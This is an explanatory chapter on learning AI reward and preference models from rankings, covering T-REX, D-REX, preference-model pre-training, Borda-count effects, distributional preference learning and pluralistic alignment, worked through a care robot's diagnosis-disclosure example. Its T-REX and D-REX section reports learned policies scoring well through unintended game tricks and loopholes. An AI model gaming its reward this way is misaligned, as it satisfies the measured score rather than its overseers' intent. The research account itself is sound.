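A care robot that can take only one action needs a single standard for choosing it. The developer already has some of the data for this, because the 100 demonstrators ranked Tell, Withhold and Ask as well as writing out their favourite. CAIL used a few rankings to weight each demonstration in imitation. The developer can instead use rankings, or simple labels of good and bad, to train a preference model, and then train the policy to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

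### What a ranking adds

Ranking two demonstrations shows a learner what to avoid as well as what to copy, and the difference between them suggests how to improve. Suppose a novice drives a route in 30 minutes on Monday and 25 on Tuesday. A policy that imitates both trips will take 25 to 30 minutes. But if the learner infers that Tuesday's trip was better because it had fewer stops, it can look for a route with even fewer stops and perhaps arrive in 20 minutes.

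Rankings also narrow down the possible reward functions. A single strict comparison rules out the function that gives zero to everything, which no demonstration can do. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) study reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that a complete ranking of policies narrows the possible weights at least as much as knowing only the best policy. If a developer could pick comparisons at random, each would halve the range of possible weights, so about seven would remove 99% of it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons this way in practice.

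According to *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations because a comparison can involve any two behaviours, while a demonstration implies only that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting point.

Comparisons work best alongside demonstrations. In simulations for *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a learner that used both lost less reward than one that used demonstrations alone, and needed fewer rounds than one that used comparisons alone. But when actions are numbers, comparisons leave most of the possible actions unconstrained, as *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) points out. For example, if steering 10 degrees left is better than 30 degrees left, 5 degrees left might be better still or much worse.

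### T-REX and D-REX

Two methods from 2019 turned these ideas into working systems. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They wanted to overcome a limit of most IRL methods, which look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal and therefore seldom do much better than the demonstrator. For Atari video games, T-REX works as follows:

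1. Rank 12 recorded games from worst to best.
2. Pick two of them and cut a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each. Label the clip from the higher-ranked game as better. Repeat until there are 6,000 pairs of clips.
3. Train a neural network to score each observation, so that the better clip in each pair has the higher total. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with each clip's total as its score.
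4. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to collect high scores.

The demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing agents. T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than twice as high in four. The table compares T-REX with a version of direct imitation that had to infer the demonstrator's actions from the screen.

| Game | Best demonstration | Direct imitation | T-REX |
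|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 586.8 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,345.8 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

A high score did not always mean that T-REX had learned an accurate reward function. In Q\*bert, its reward function predicted real scores poorly, but the policy scored well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick it found by chance and that no demonstration contained. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward function that favored long games that neither player clearly won.

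Brown, Goo and Niekum's D-REX needs no human rankings. It trains a policy by direct imitation, then deliberately makes it worse by adding noise. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, the policy takes a random action a quarter of the time. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more and passes the ranking to T-REX. Whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The method requires only that the imitating policy be clearly better than random. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. Its huge score in Q\*bert came from a known loophole in the game.

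Both methods assume that a single true reward function exists, that the demonstrator is trying to maximise it, and that a correct ranking agrees with it. They can fail even when these assumptions hold. Kim and colleagues give a one-step counterexample to the objective that T-REX and D-REX share, in which every comparison agrees with the true reward function.

T-REX tolerates some mistakes in the ranking. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked fairly well when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The researchers also paid people to compare the Atari demonstrations. They collected six judgements on each pair, kept the most common one and dropped ties. These labels agreed with the real game scores only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

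Those percentages make sense because a game has a score. The diagnosis question has none, so a developer would have to decide whose order is correct before counting anyone's ranking as a mistake. If the developer chose the majority's order (Ask, then Withhold, then Tell), 125 of the demonstrators' 300 pairwise preferences, or 42%, would count as errors. Keeping only the most common judgement on each pair would discard all 125 of those preferences.

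Extrapolation also becomes riskier when demonstrators disagree about values. A Tell writer ranks Tell highest, then Ask, then Withhold. A policy that extrapolated from this ranking might give every patient a blunt prognosis, including those who had asked not to hear it. Withhold writers rank the three in the reverse order, and a policy that extrapolated from their rankings might lie to a patient who asked outright. Direct imitation at least keeps the policy to answers that somebody gave. Going beyond the best demonstration helps in Breakout, where everybody wants more points, but on a contested question it could lead to behaviour that even the person who ranked the demonstrations would reject.

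### When an annotator cannot choose

Annotators often can't say which of two similar demonstrations is better. In *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study annotators who can tell an expert's demonstration from a non-expert's but can't rank two demonstrations by experts or two by non-experts. The annotator sees two demonstrations at a time and puts one in the "better" pile and the other in the "worse", choosing at random when they seem equal.

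Write α for the share of expert demonstrations in the original collection. The better pile is then 2α − α² expert, and the worse pile α². If 30% of the demonstrations come from experts, experts supply 51% of the better pile and 9% of the worse one. A policy that imitated the better pile would be copying non-experts almost half the time. But both piles are mixtures of the same two kinds of behaviour, in proportions that depend only on α, so the learner can subtract the non-experts' part:

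expert behaviour = (1 + α)/(2α) × better pile − (1 − α)/(2α) × worse pile

For α = 0.3, the two multipliers are about 2.17 and 1.17. If a manoeuvre makes up 40% of the actions in the better pile and 20% of those in the worse pile, experts must use it about 63% of the time. When the developer doesn't know α, the method estimates α from how well a classifier can tell the piles apart.

Cai and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. With a two-legged walker and only 10% expert demonstrations, their method scored 3,343 when given α and 3,365 when it had to estimate α, slightly above the experts' average of 3,204. T-REX scored 1,007 and D-REX 559. The researchers had trained T-REX to treat every demonstration in the better pile as superior to every one in the worse pile. With so few expert demonstrations, about 80% of those comparisons were between two demonstrations of the same kind,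 so most of the preference labels T-REX learned from were effectively random.

A developer should therefore record ties as ties, along with why the annotator couldn't choose. Someone who hesitates between two clumsy attempts to walk probably thinks they are equally bad, while someone who hesitates between Tell and Withhold may think each answer is right in one important way and wrong in another. Breaking ties with a coin toss treats both cases alike, and over many pairs the tosses cancel out, leaving no sign that the question was hard. The method also needs everyone to agree on who the experts are. If a Tell writer sorted the diagnosis answers, the method would recover Tell as the "expert" behaviour.

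### Imitation, labels and comparisons in language models

Collecting comparisons takes effort, so a developer will want to know when they teach a language model more than good examples would. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, examined this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of training:

- **Imitation.** The model learns to produce the good answer in each pair and never sees the bad one.
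- **Good/bad labels.** The model learns to separate correct examples from incorrect ones.
- **Ranked comparisons.** The model learns to give the better of two examples a higher score, where quality is a matter of degree.

They used the Bradley–Terry loss for both labels and comparisons. They turned each label into a pair by attaching the correct label to one copy of the text and the incorrect label to another. For example, a description of someone keeping a lost wallet followed by "unacceptable" would have to score higher than the same description followed by "acceptable". To use an imitation-trained model as a judge, they checked whether it gave the better answer a higher probability, averaging the log-probability over tokens so that longer answers were not at a disadvantage.

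| Task | Type | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code Correctness | Good/bad | Whether a Python function passes its tests |
| Lambada | Good/bad | Which word completes a passage |
| Commonsense morality, deontology, justice, virtue | Good/bad | Whether an action, a claim or a description of character is right |
| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | Which of two summaries people preferred |
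| HellaSwag | Ranked | Which continuation of an event is most sensible |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | Which of two situations is more pleasant |

On the three ranked tasks, models trained on comparisons did much better than models trained by imitation, and the advantage tended to grow with model size. On the good/bad tasks, the two performed about equally well.

The researchers' explanation for the ranked tasks is that imitation works poorly when quality is a matter of degree. Training only on the very best examples leaves little data, and training on everything teaches the model to copy mediocre work. Comparisons let the model learn from mediocre examples without copying them.

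Labels might add so little on the moral tasks partly because imitation already teaches the model what not to do. If "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are the only possible answers, a model that learns to make one more likely must make the other less likely.

That reason does not apply to code, where a function can be wrong in many ways. The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions, had their models write new versions, and ran tests to label each version correct or incorrect. They then had each trained model pick the best of up to 100 attempts. Training on the labels worked little better than imitation. Giving the label-trained model more attempts to choose from sometimes made its pick less likely to be correct, presumably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that the model scores too highly. Similar work on mathematics problems had found a clearer benefit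 from learning to separate right from wrong. The researchers suggest that their imitation models were unusually strong because they had already been trained on so much Python.

The general pattern is plausible, but it rests on three ranked tasks, and the researchers admit that the distinction between ranked and good/bad tasks can be ambiguous. Code, for example, can be judged by whether it passes a test or by its quality, which is a matter of degree. HellaSwag marks one continuation as correct, so it could count as a good/bad task, but the researchers treat it as ranked because the correct continuation is only the most sensible one available.

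The diagnosis question is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who thinks concealment is a serious wrong will see Withhold as simply unacceptable, while someone who weighs honesty against distress will see three answers of differing merit. By choosing a format for collecting judgements, the developer favours one of these views before anyone has judged an answer.

### Why rankings transferred less well than labels

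Askell and colleagues then turned to a practical problem. Careful human comparisons are expensive, but the internet is full of cheap ones. They added a stage, preference model pre-training, in which a language model learned from millions of public comparisons before it saw a small set of careful ones. Their sources were:

- **Stack Exchange**, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more votes counted as better (5.8 million pairs).
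- **Reddit**, where the comment with more votes counted as better (1.1 million pairs).
- **Wikipedia**, where the text after an editor had removed suspected vandalism counted as better than the text before (1.4 million pairs).

This extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters. The benefit was largest when the later training used only 500 carefully prepared pairs, and smaller with 5,000.

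The researchers tried the public data in two forms. The first kept the original comparisons, in which A was better than B. The second replaced each comparison with two new ones: A labeled "good" had to outscore A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" had to outscore B labeled "good". In this form, the model never had to compare A with B directly.

To the surprise of some of the researchers, labels did better than comparisons here, even though comparisons had done so well on the ranked tasks. Averaged over the later tasks, models that had started with labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate after 500 careful pairs and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

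One hypothesis is that a model trained on a ranking learns a detailed order, which may differ from the one it needs later. The model would then have to undo the old order before it could learn the new one. Training on labels of good and bad would leave it with a much looser order, so it would have less to undo.

They tested this idea with invented data. The target was a random ordering of the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ. They made four more rankings by applying 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps to the target order. Ten swaps move about 3% of the combinations, and 640 move about 85%. They also made a set of labels that called the top half of the target order good and the bottom half bad. Each model first trained on one of these five datasets and then learned the target order from comparisons.

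The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples the model needed afterwards. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it would have done better with no earlier training. The labels were about as useful as the ranking with 40 swaps, which made them worse than a nearly correct ranking but much better than a badly scrambled one.

This supports the part of the explanation about rankings, since learning the wrong order clearly did harm. It is weaker evidence for the part about labels, because the researchers took the labels from the target order, which made every label correct. The labels left out the order within each half, about half of all possible comparisons, but they taught the model nothing it later had to unlearn. In the real experiment, the labels came from the same votes as the rankings and could be just as wrong for the later task. A fairer test would have split each scrambled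 ranking into a good half and a bad half and trained on those labels.

The distinction matters when values conflict. Suppose a developer takes a preference model that learned from a community that favours Tell and retrains it for families who favour Withhold. If the model has learned that Tell is good and Withhold is bad, the developer has to reverse both judgements, however coarse they are. Labels would help only with finer differences, such as how the first community ranked several versions of Tell.

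### Why an imitation loss helped

Askell and colleagues improved the pre-training stage further by adding imitation to it:

total loss = comparison loss + imitation loss on the good example

The model learned to predict the good example's text and to score it at the same time. The researchers compared four ways to prepare a model for the careful comparisons.

| Preparation | Effect on later learning |
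|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| Imitation loss only | About the same as the baseline |
| Comparison loss only | Better with few careful pairs, eventually worse |
| Both losses | Consistently better |

Neither loss helped much by itself, so the benefit must come from combining them. The researchers think that a model trained only on comparisons tends to pick up superficial cues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, which predict votes on Reddit but not the quality of a summary. They suggest that also having to predict the text forces the model to keep track of what the text means. This is a hypothesis, and they did not examine what the models had learned internally.

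Later work is consistent with this idea. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining, and its method keeps a preference model's internal representations close to those of the original model. *GRAM* (2025) trains a preference model to write two answers to each prompt before training it on any human preferences.

When people disagree, the imitation loss also teaches the model to write both sides' answers, as SFT would. That does little harm in a preference model, which only has to score answers.

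### What more data does and does not improve

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, repeated the pre-training idea on a larger scale. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, then tested them on three kinds of judgement. They say they followed Askell and colleagues in using good/bad labels, but they trained on pairs ordered by votes, so their work does not retest the advantage of labels over rankings.

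On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent replies to the wrong question, performance improved steadily with more data and larger models. On tests with an objectively correct answer, the largest model improved consistently with more data, while the smallest didn't improve at all. But on subjective tests, where the task was to predict which of two answers people or GPT-4 had preferred, more data didn't help at any model size.

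Wang and colleagues suspect that the preferences in their training data conflict with those in the subjective tests. They could measure one such conflict. As training went on, their models relied less on length, while some tests rewarded longer answers. When they corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but more data still didn't help. They propose that other conflicts explain this, and mention emotional and cultural differences they could not control for. That is a reasonable guess, but inconsistent annotators could have the same effect.

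Early in training, the models learned the majority's preference much more easily. The longer answer had won in most pairs, and a model soon judged those pairs correctly 82% of the time. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, its accuracy began at 57% and improved only slowly. These exceptions eventually led the model to learn a better criterion than length, but there may be no better criterion to learn when the minority simply holds a different value.

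The pre-training was still a useful starting point. After further training on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the largest model was 69.3% accurate on a test about code, compared with 60.8% without the pre-training. The gain was smaller on people's choices between chatbot answers, from 64.8% to 66.7%. Results on harmlessness were mixed.

The margin by which an answer had won made little difference. Models that learned from pairs of answers one or two votes apart predicted human choices 63.1% of the time, and models that learned from pairs at least 11 votes apart did so 62.5% of the time. Developers therefore need not throw away close results. But a pair ordered by votes records only the winner. If the 100 demonstrators each voted for their favourite answer, Tell would beat Withhold by 45 to 35, and the training data would contain one pair in which Tell is better, with no record of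 the 35 votes for Withhold.

More pairs do not guarantee a better preference model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested nearly all the popular public preference datasets, separately and combined, and none did as well as its own carefully selected mixture.

### Pre-training without a ranking

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, point out that for any standard by which one answer is better, there is often an opposite standard by which it is worse. Their method, POLAR, therefore pre-trains a reward model on a task that doesn't require judging which answer is better. The reward model is given three answers to a prompt, two from the same language model and one from a different one, and learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same language model. Afterwards, it can score an answer by how closely it resembles a reference answer.

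POLAR uses people's preferences in a second stage of training. Someone ranks three answers, the best becomes the reference, and the model learns that the second-best is closer to the reference than the worst is. On tests of preference, a 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was on average 5.8 points more accurate than the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM. The comparison somewhat favours POLAR because only POLAR is given a reference answer.

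POLAR could fit all the rankings in the diagnosis example at once, whereas a preference model that gives each answer one score can't fit all three groups' rankings. When Tell is the reference answer, Ask is closer than Withhold. When Withhold is the reference, Ask is closer than Tell, and when Ask is the reference, Withhold is closer than Tell. All three can be true if Ask lies between the other two, slightly nearer to Withhold. But POLAR only postpones the choice between answers, because somebody has to supply the reference before it can score anything, and a developer who supplies Tell will get a policy that recommends Tell.

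### Two ways to convert the diagnosis answers

Most developers want a single score for each answer, so they have to convert the demonstrations into pairs or labels. Two conversions that both seem reasonable give different answers the highest score.

Suppose the developer has only the written answers and counts each as beating the other two. Tell then beats Withhold 45 times and loses to it 35 times. Tell beats Ask 45 times and loses 20 times, and Withhold beats Ask 35 times and loses 20 times. The Bradley–Terry formula matches these results exactly if each answer's score is the logarithm of the number of people who wrote it. It then gives Tell a 45/80 chance of beating Withhold and a 45/65 chance of beating Ask, and gives Withhold a 35/55 chance of beating Ask. The fitted scores for Tell, Withhold and Ask are therefore log 45, log 35 and log 20, or about 3.81, 3.56 and 3.00, so Tell ranks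 first.

Now suppose the developer asks each demonstrator to mark their top two answers as good and the other as bad. All 100 mark Ask as good. The 55 who wrote Withhold or Ask also mark Withhold as good, and only the 45 who wrote Tell mark Tell as good. Ask therefore ranks first by a wide margin, and Tell ranks last.

| Conversion | Tell | Withhold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each written answer beats the other two (fitted score) | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.00 |
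| Only the first choice is good (number of marks) | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| The top two choices are good (number of marks) | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Both rows reflect the same preferences, and every comparison in the first row is true, since each person prefers the answer they wrote to both alternatives. The first conversion leaves out how each person ranks the two answers they didn't write, and adding those 100 comparisons would put Ask first.

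In the label format of Askell and colleagues, the gap between an answer's score as "good" and its score as "bad" would approach the logarithm of the ratio of its good marks to its bad ones. If each person's top two answers are marked as good, the gap is about 0.2 for Withhold and −0.2 for Tell. For Ask, which has no bad marks, the gap would keep growing as long as training continued, so a preference model could become extremely confident in an answer that only 20 people put first.

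Developers who have no rankings sometimes generate the losing answers automatically, and their method also affects the scores. If D-REX's noise replaced the written answers with Tell, Withhold or Ask, chosen at random with equal probability, and the developer counted every written answer as better than every random one, the fitted scores would again be the logarithms of 45, 35 and 20, plus a shared constant. Ask would score lowest merely because it was the least common written answer.

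Askell and colleagues tried something similar by pairing human-written Reddit comments with a model's imitations and labelling the human comment as better. If the same method were applied to a model that gave the three diagnosis answers in exactly the demonstrators' proportions, Tell would lose to Withhold as often as it won, and all three answers would get the same score. The preference model would therefore learn nothing about which recommendation people prefer, though it might still learn to recognise human writing.

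Requiring people to mark exactly two answers as good forces them to approve of their second choice even if they find it unacceptable. The developer could instead let people mark as many answers as they would accept. If everyone would accept Ask as well as their first choice, Ask gets 100 marks, Tell 45 and Withhold 35. Tell wins again if everyone accepts only their first choice.

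## What a preference model learns when the rankings disagree

All 100 demonstrators ranked Tell, Withhold and Ask, so the developer does not have to convert the written answers into pairs or labels. Each ranking yields three comparisons, giving a preference model 300 to train on.

| Pair | People on each side | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask or Tell | 55 to 45 | 60% to 40% |
| Ask or Withhold | 65 to 35 | 60% to 40% |
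| Withhold or Tell | 55 to 45 | 50% to 50% |

The last column comes from fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all 300 comparisons. If we set Tell's score to 0, Withhold also scores 0 and Ask scores ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Only 20 people wrote Ask, so direct imitation recommends it least often, yet the preference model scores it highest. Tell and Withhold tie, although 55 of the 100 people prefer Withhold to Tell.

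### Why the order follows the Borda count

Training raises the score of an answer that wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers the score of one that wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Ask won 120 of its 200 comparisons, while Tell and Withhold won 90 each. If Tell and Withhold have equal scores, the model predicts 50 wins for each against the other, so it must predict 40 wins for each against Ask. Ask must then have a 60% chance of beating either of them, so its score must be higher than theirs by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5.

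Similar reasoning works for any number of answers if people compare every pair equally often. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance of beating each rival, so its predicted total of wins is also higher. Since predicted and actual totals match, the scores rank the answers by total wins.

Voting theorists call this order the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Ask gets 120 points, and Tell and Withhold get 90 each. Tell's ten extra first places are worth 20 points, the same as Withhold's 20 second places. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result, including for training that penalises large scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

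### How the choice of comparisons changes the scores

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes an answer's Borda count as its chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn comparison answer. The scores therefore depend on which answers the developer puts up for comparison, and how often. A common way to fit the Bradley–Terry model shows where this enters. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks scientists' research proposals, gives each one a strength s and repeats this update until the strengths stop changing:

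new s_i = (wins of i) / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)]

Here n_ij is the number of times people compared i with j, and an answer's score is the logarithm of its strength. The next table keeps everyone's preferences fixed and changes only how often the developer asks about each pair.

| Comparisons collected | Tell | Withhold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Pairs drawn from the imitation-trained policy's answers | 0 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
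| No comparisons of Tell with Withhold | 0 | −0.42 | 0.20 |
| No comparisons of Tell with Ask | 0 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| No comparisons of Withhold with Ask | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Drawing pairs from the policy's own answers is realistic, since developers often ask people to compare what the model already writes. If the policy has learned the demonstrators' proportions, about half of the pairs with different recommendations compare Tell with Withhold. Withhold usually wins those, so it moves slightly ahead of Tell. If people never compare the two, Tell comes out well ahead, because it does better against Ask than Withhold does. In this example, no answer can rank above Ask, however often each pair is compared, although Withhold can tie with it.

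But adding an answer can change the winner. Suppose the developer includes a clumsily worded copy of the Withhold answer, and everybody ranks it directly below the original. With four answers, a first place is worth 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1. Withhold now gets 190 points and Ask 185, so the preference model scores Withhold highest. Nobody has changed how they rank the original three answers, and 65 of the 100 people still prefer Ask to Withhold. A policy that often writes poor versions of one recommendation could produce this effect by accident.

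### What comparisons cannot show

Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse these problems as cases of hidden context, meaning anything that influences a comparison but is not given to the preference model. A person's values are hidden context if the data don't record who made each comparison. Passing moods and instructions that differed between batches of data are also hidden context.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds independent, identically distributed random variation to each answer's average value, then under mild conditions the preference model still ranks the answers by average value. This assumption reasonably describes careless annotators, but it does not fit the diagnosis example, where the people who like Tell most like Withhold least.

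Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Because comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them, the majority's comparisons train the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a small inconvenience, but a student who needs the grant may never learn how to afford college.

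A preference model can fail to rank first an option that has the highest average value and that most people prefer to each alternative. In another of their examples, option A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, option B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and option C is worth 2 to everybody. A has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B wins 65% of its comparisons overall while A wins 60%, and the preference model scores B highest.

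Better training cannot recover the averages, because populations with different averages can produce the same comparisons. Suppose half the population prefers Tell to Ask and half prefers Ask. If the Tell supporters each gain 3 from Tell and the others each lose 1, the average favours Tell. If the supporters each gain 1 and the others each lose 3, the average favours Ask, but the comparisons are the same. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a related result, that the population's average utility cannot be recovered if each user provides only one comparison.

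Ignoring how strongly people feel can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences would be dangerous. Under the Borda count, nobody gains influence by claiming to care a thousand times more than everyone else, although people can still gain by misreporting the order of their preferences. But in the Pell Grant example, the strong preference reflects a real need, and a developer would have to learn that from something other than more comparisons.

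### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the preference model to give each answer a range of possible scores. They call this distributional preference learning and test two versions. One gives each answer an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The other version divides the scale into ten evenly spaced scores and gives each answer a probability for every one. A wide spread should warn the developer that something hidden affects how people judge the answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is itself a special case of a model that gives each answer a distribution of scores.

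The researchers measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset by dividing the variance of the answers' average scores by the total variance, which also includes the spread of scores within each answer. A value near 1 means the answers themselves explain nearly all the differences in score.

They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer and others the less harmful one. Because the prompts would have revealed which standard applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. In the mean-and-variance version, the measure was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without any labels identifying it.

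The researchers then took 187 prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer. They counted how often each preference model scored the harmful answer higher. On ordinary prompts, they measured how often the model chose the answer people had found more helpful.

| Preference model | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpful answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
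| Single score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the level an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. It penalises answers on which the standards conflict. Using it nearly halved the share of harmful choices compared with the ordinary model, but lowered helpfulness by two points. Learning a spread of scores did not help by itself, since the averages of those spreads did worse than the ordinary model's single score.

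Caution works here because everyone agrees that a chatbot should be wary of helpful but harmful answers. On the diagnosis question, caution would favour whichever answer has the fewest strong opponents. That may be sensible, but at the 1% level a very small minority could block an answer that everyone else wants.

The spreads can also mislead when values conflict. If the developer fitted the mean-and-variance version to the 300 diagnosis comparisons alone, the closest fit would give Tell a wide spread and give Ask and Withhold almost none, even though 45 people rank Withhold last. The formula treats the values of two answers as independent, but the same person judges both. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers that the model marks as contested. The developer should do this and also look at how people actually divided.

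### Merging the rankings first

A developer can settle the disagreement before training by merging several people's rankings into one. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open chatbot dataset in 2023, is a well-documented early example. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,000 volunteers wrote prompts and replies and ranked each other's replies. The project merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs:

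1. For every pair of replies, count how many people prefer each one.
2. List the winning preferences from the largest count to the smallest.
3. Accept them in that order, skipping any that would create a cycle. For example, if A already ranks above B and B above C, skip a preference for C over A.
4. Read off the ranking that results.

For the diagnosis question, the method accepts Ask over Withhold with 65 votes, then Ask over Tell and Withhold over Tell with 55 each. The merged ranking is Ask, Withhold, Tell. Tell and Withhold are no longer tied, because the method follows the majority on each pair unless a cycle prevents it. Adding a clumsy copy of Withhold would not change the winner, since Ask would beat both versions.

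A merged ranking, like a pair ordered by votes, does not record the size of each majority. If training used only these three pairs, the Bradley–Terry scores would keep moving apart as long as it continued. Kilcher and colleagues could limit the scores by adding a term to the loss, but this would not restore the missing votes.

OpenAssistant also had far fewer than 100 rankings per prompt. The settings varied during the project, but those in the paper required three rankings and allowed at most two replies to a message. With two replies, ranked pairs is a majority vote. If three of the 100 demonstrators compared Tell with Withhold, there would be a 42% chance that most of the three preferred Tell, even though most of the 100 preferred Withhold.

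The project used the merged rankings in both stages of training. For SFT, it trained one set of models on only the top-ranked conversations and another on a mixture of datasets that included the top two replies from OpenAssistant. If the developer treated the diagnosis answers in the same way, the policy would learn only Ask in the first case, and Ask and Withhold in the second. It would never see Tell, the most common answer. The project then trained its preference models on comparisons from the same rankings, so a preference model trained this way on the diagnosis answers would also favour Ask.

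These rankings compared human demonstrations, whereas the InstructGPT project had people rank its own model's answers. Kilcher and colleagues report that further training against the preference model improved some test results but not others, and they suspect that ranking human demonstrations is part of the reason. A preference model that has only seen human writing may judge a language model's typical mistakes poorly.

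In its guidelines, the project told volunteers not to rank replies by their personal beliefs, and to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. That works for a question about chemistry, but on the diagnosis question, a volunteer can hardly decide which advice is more helpful without a view of what families owe each other. The volunteers were also an unusual group. In a survey with 270 responses, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

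### Does keeping the disagreement help?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of handling disagreement between raters, using the same data for each. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, rated 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters of the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

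Some of the disagreement correlated with participants' demographics. Men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating a response as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants.

The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. The rating scale made a similar difference. Compared with no training, ratings on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, ratings collapsed to three points by 0.225, and ratings collapsed to two points by 0.198. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered much more.

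| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data, since only about 15% of the responses had unanimous ratings. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does. An average still reflects a single rating of "very toxic" that a majority vote would discard.

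This is good evidence against throwing away minority ratings, at least when the aim is to reduce toxicity. It is weaker evidence that the resulting models represent the minority. The outcome was one toxicity score from one model, and lower always counted as better. Someone who found the original responses inoffensive might think the training had gone too far. Drawing up a similar table for the diagnosis question would require first deciding which recommendation counts as an improvement.

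### A set of preference models in the right proportions

Another option is to train several preference models whose rankings differ as people's do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the diagnosis question, three reward functions with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, each ranking the answers as the corresponding group does, would be perfectly calibrated.

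The method needs several people's judgements on each pair, but no record of who they were. It builds the set one model at a time:

1. Train a preference model to match the share of people who prefer each answer.
2. Measure how far the current set is from the recorded share on every pair.
3. Train another model on those remaining errors and add it to the set.
4. Readjust all the weights, then repeat from step 2.

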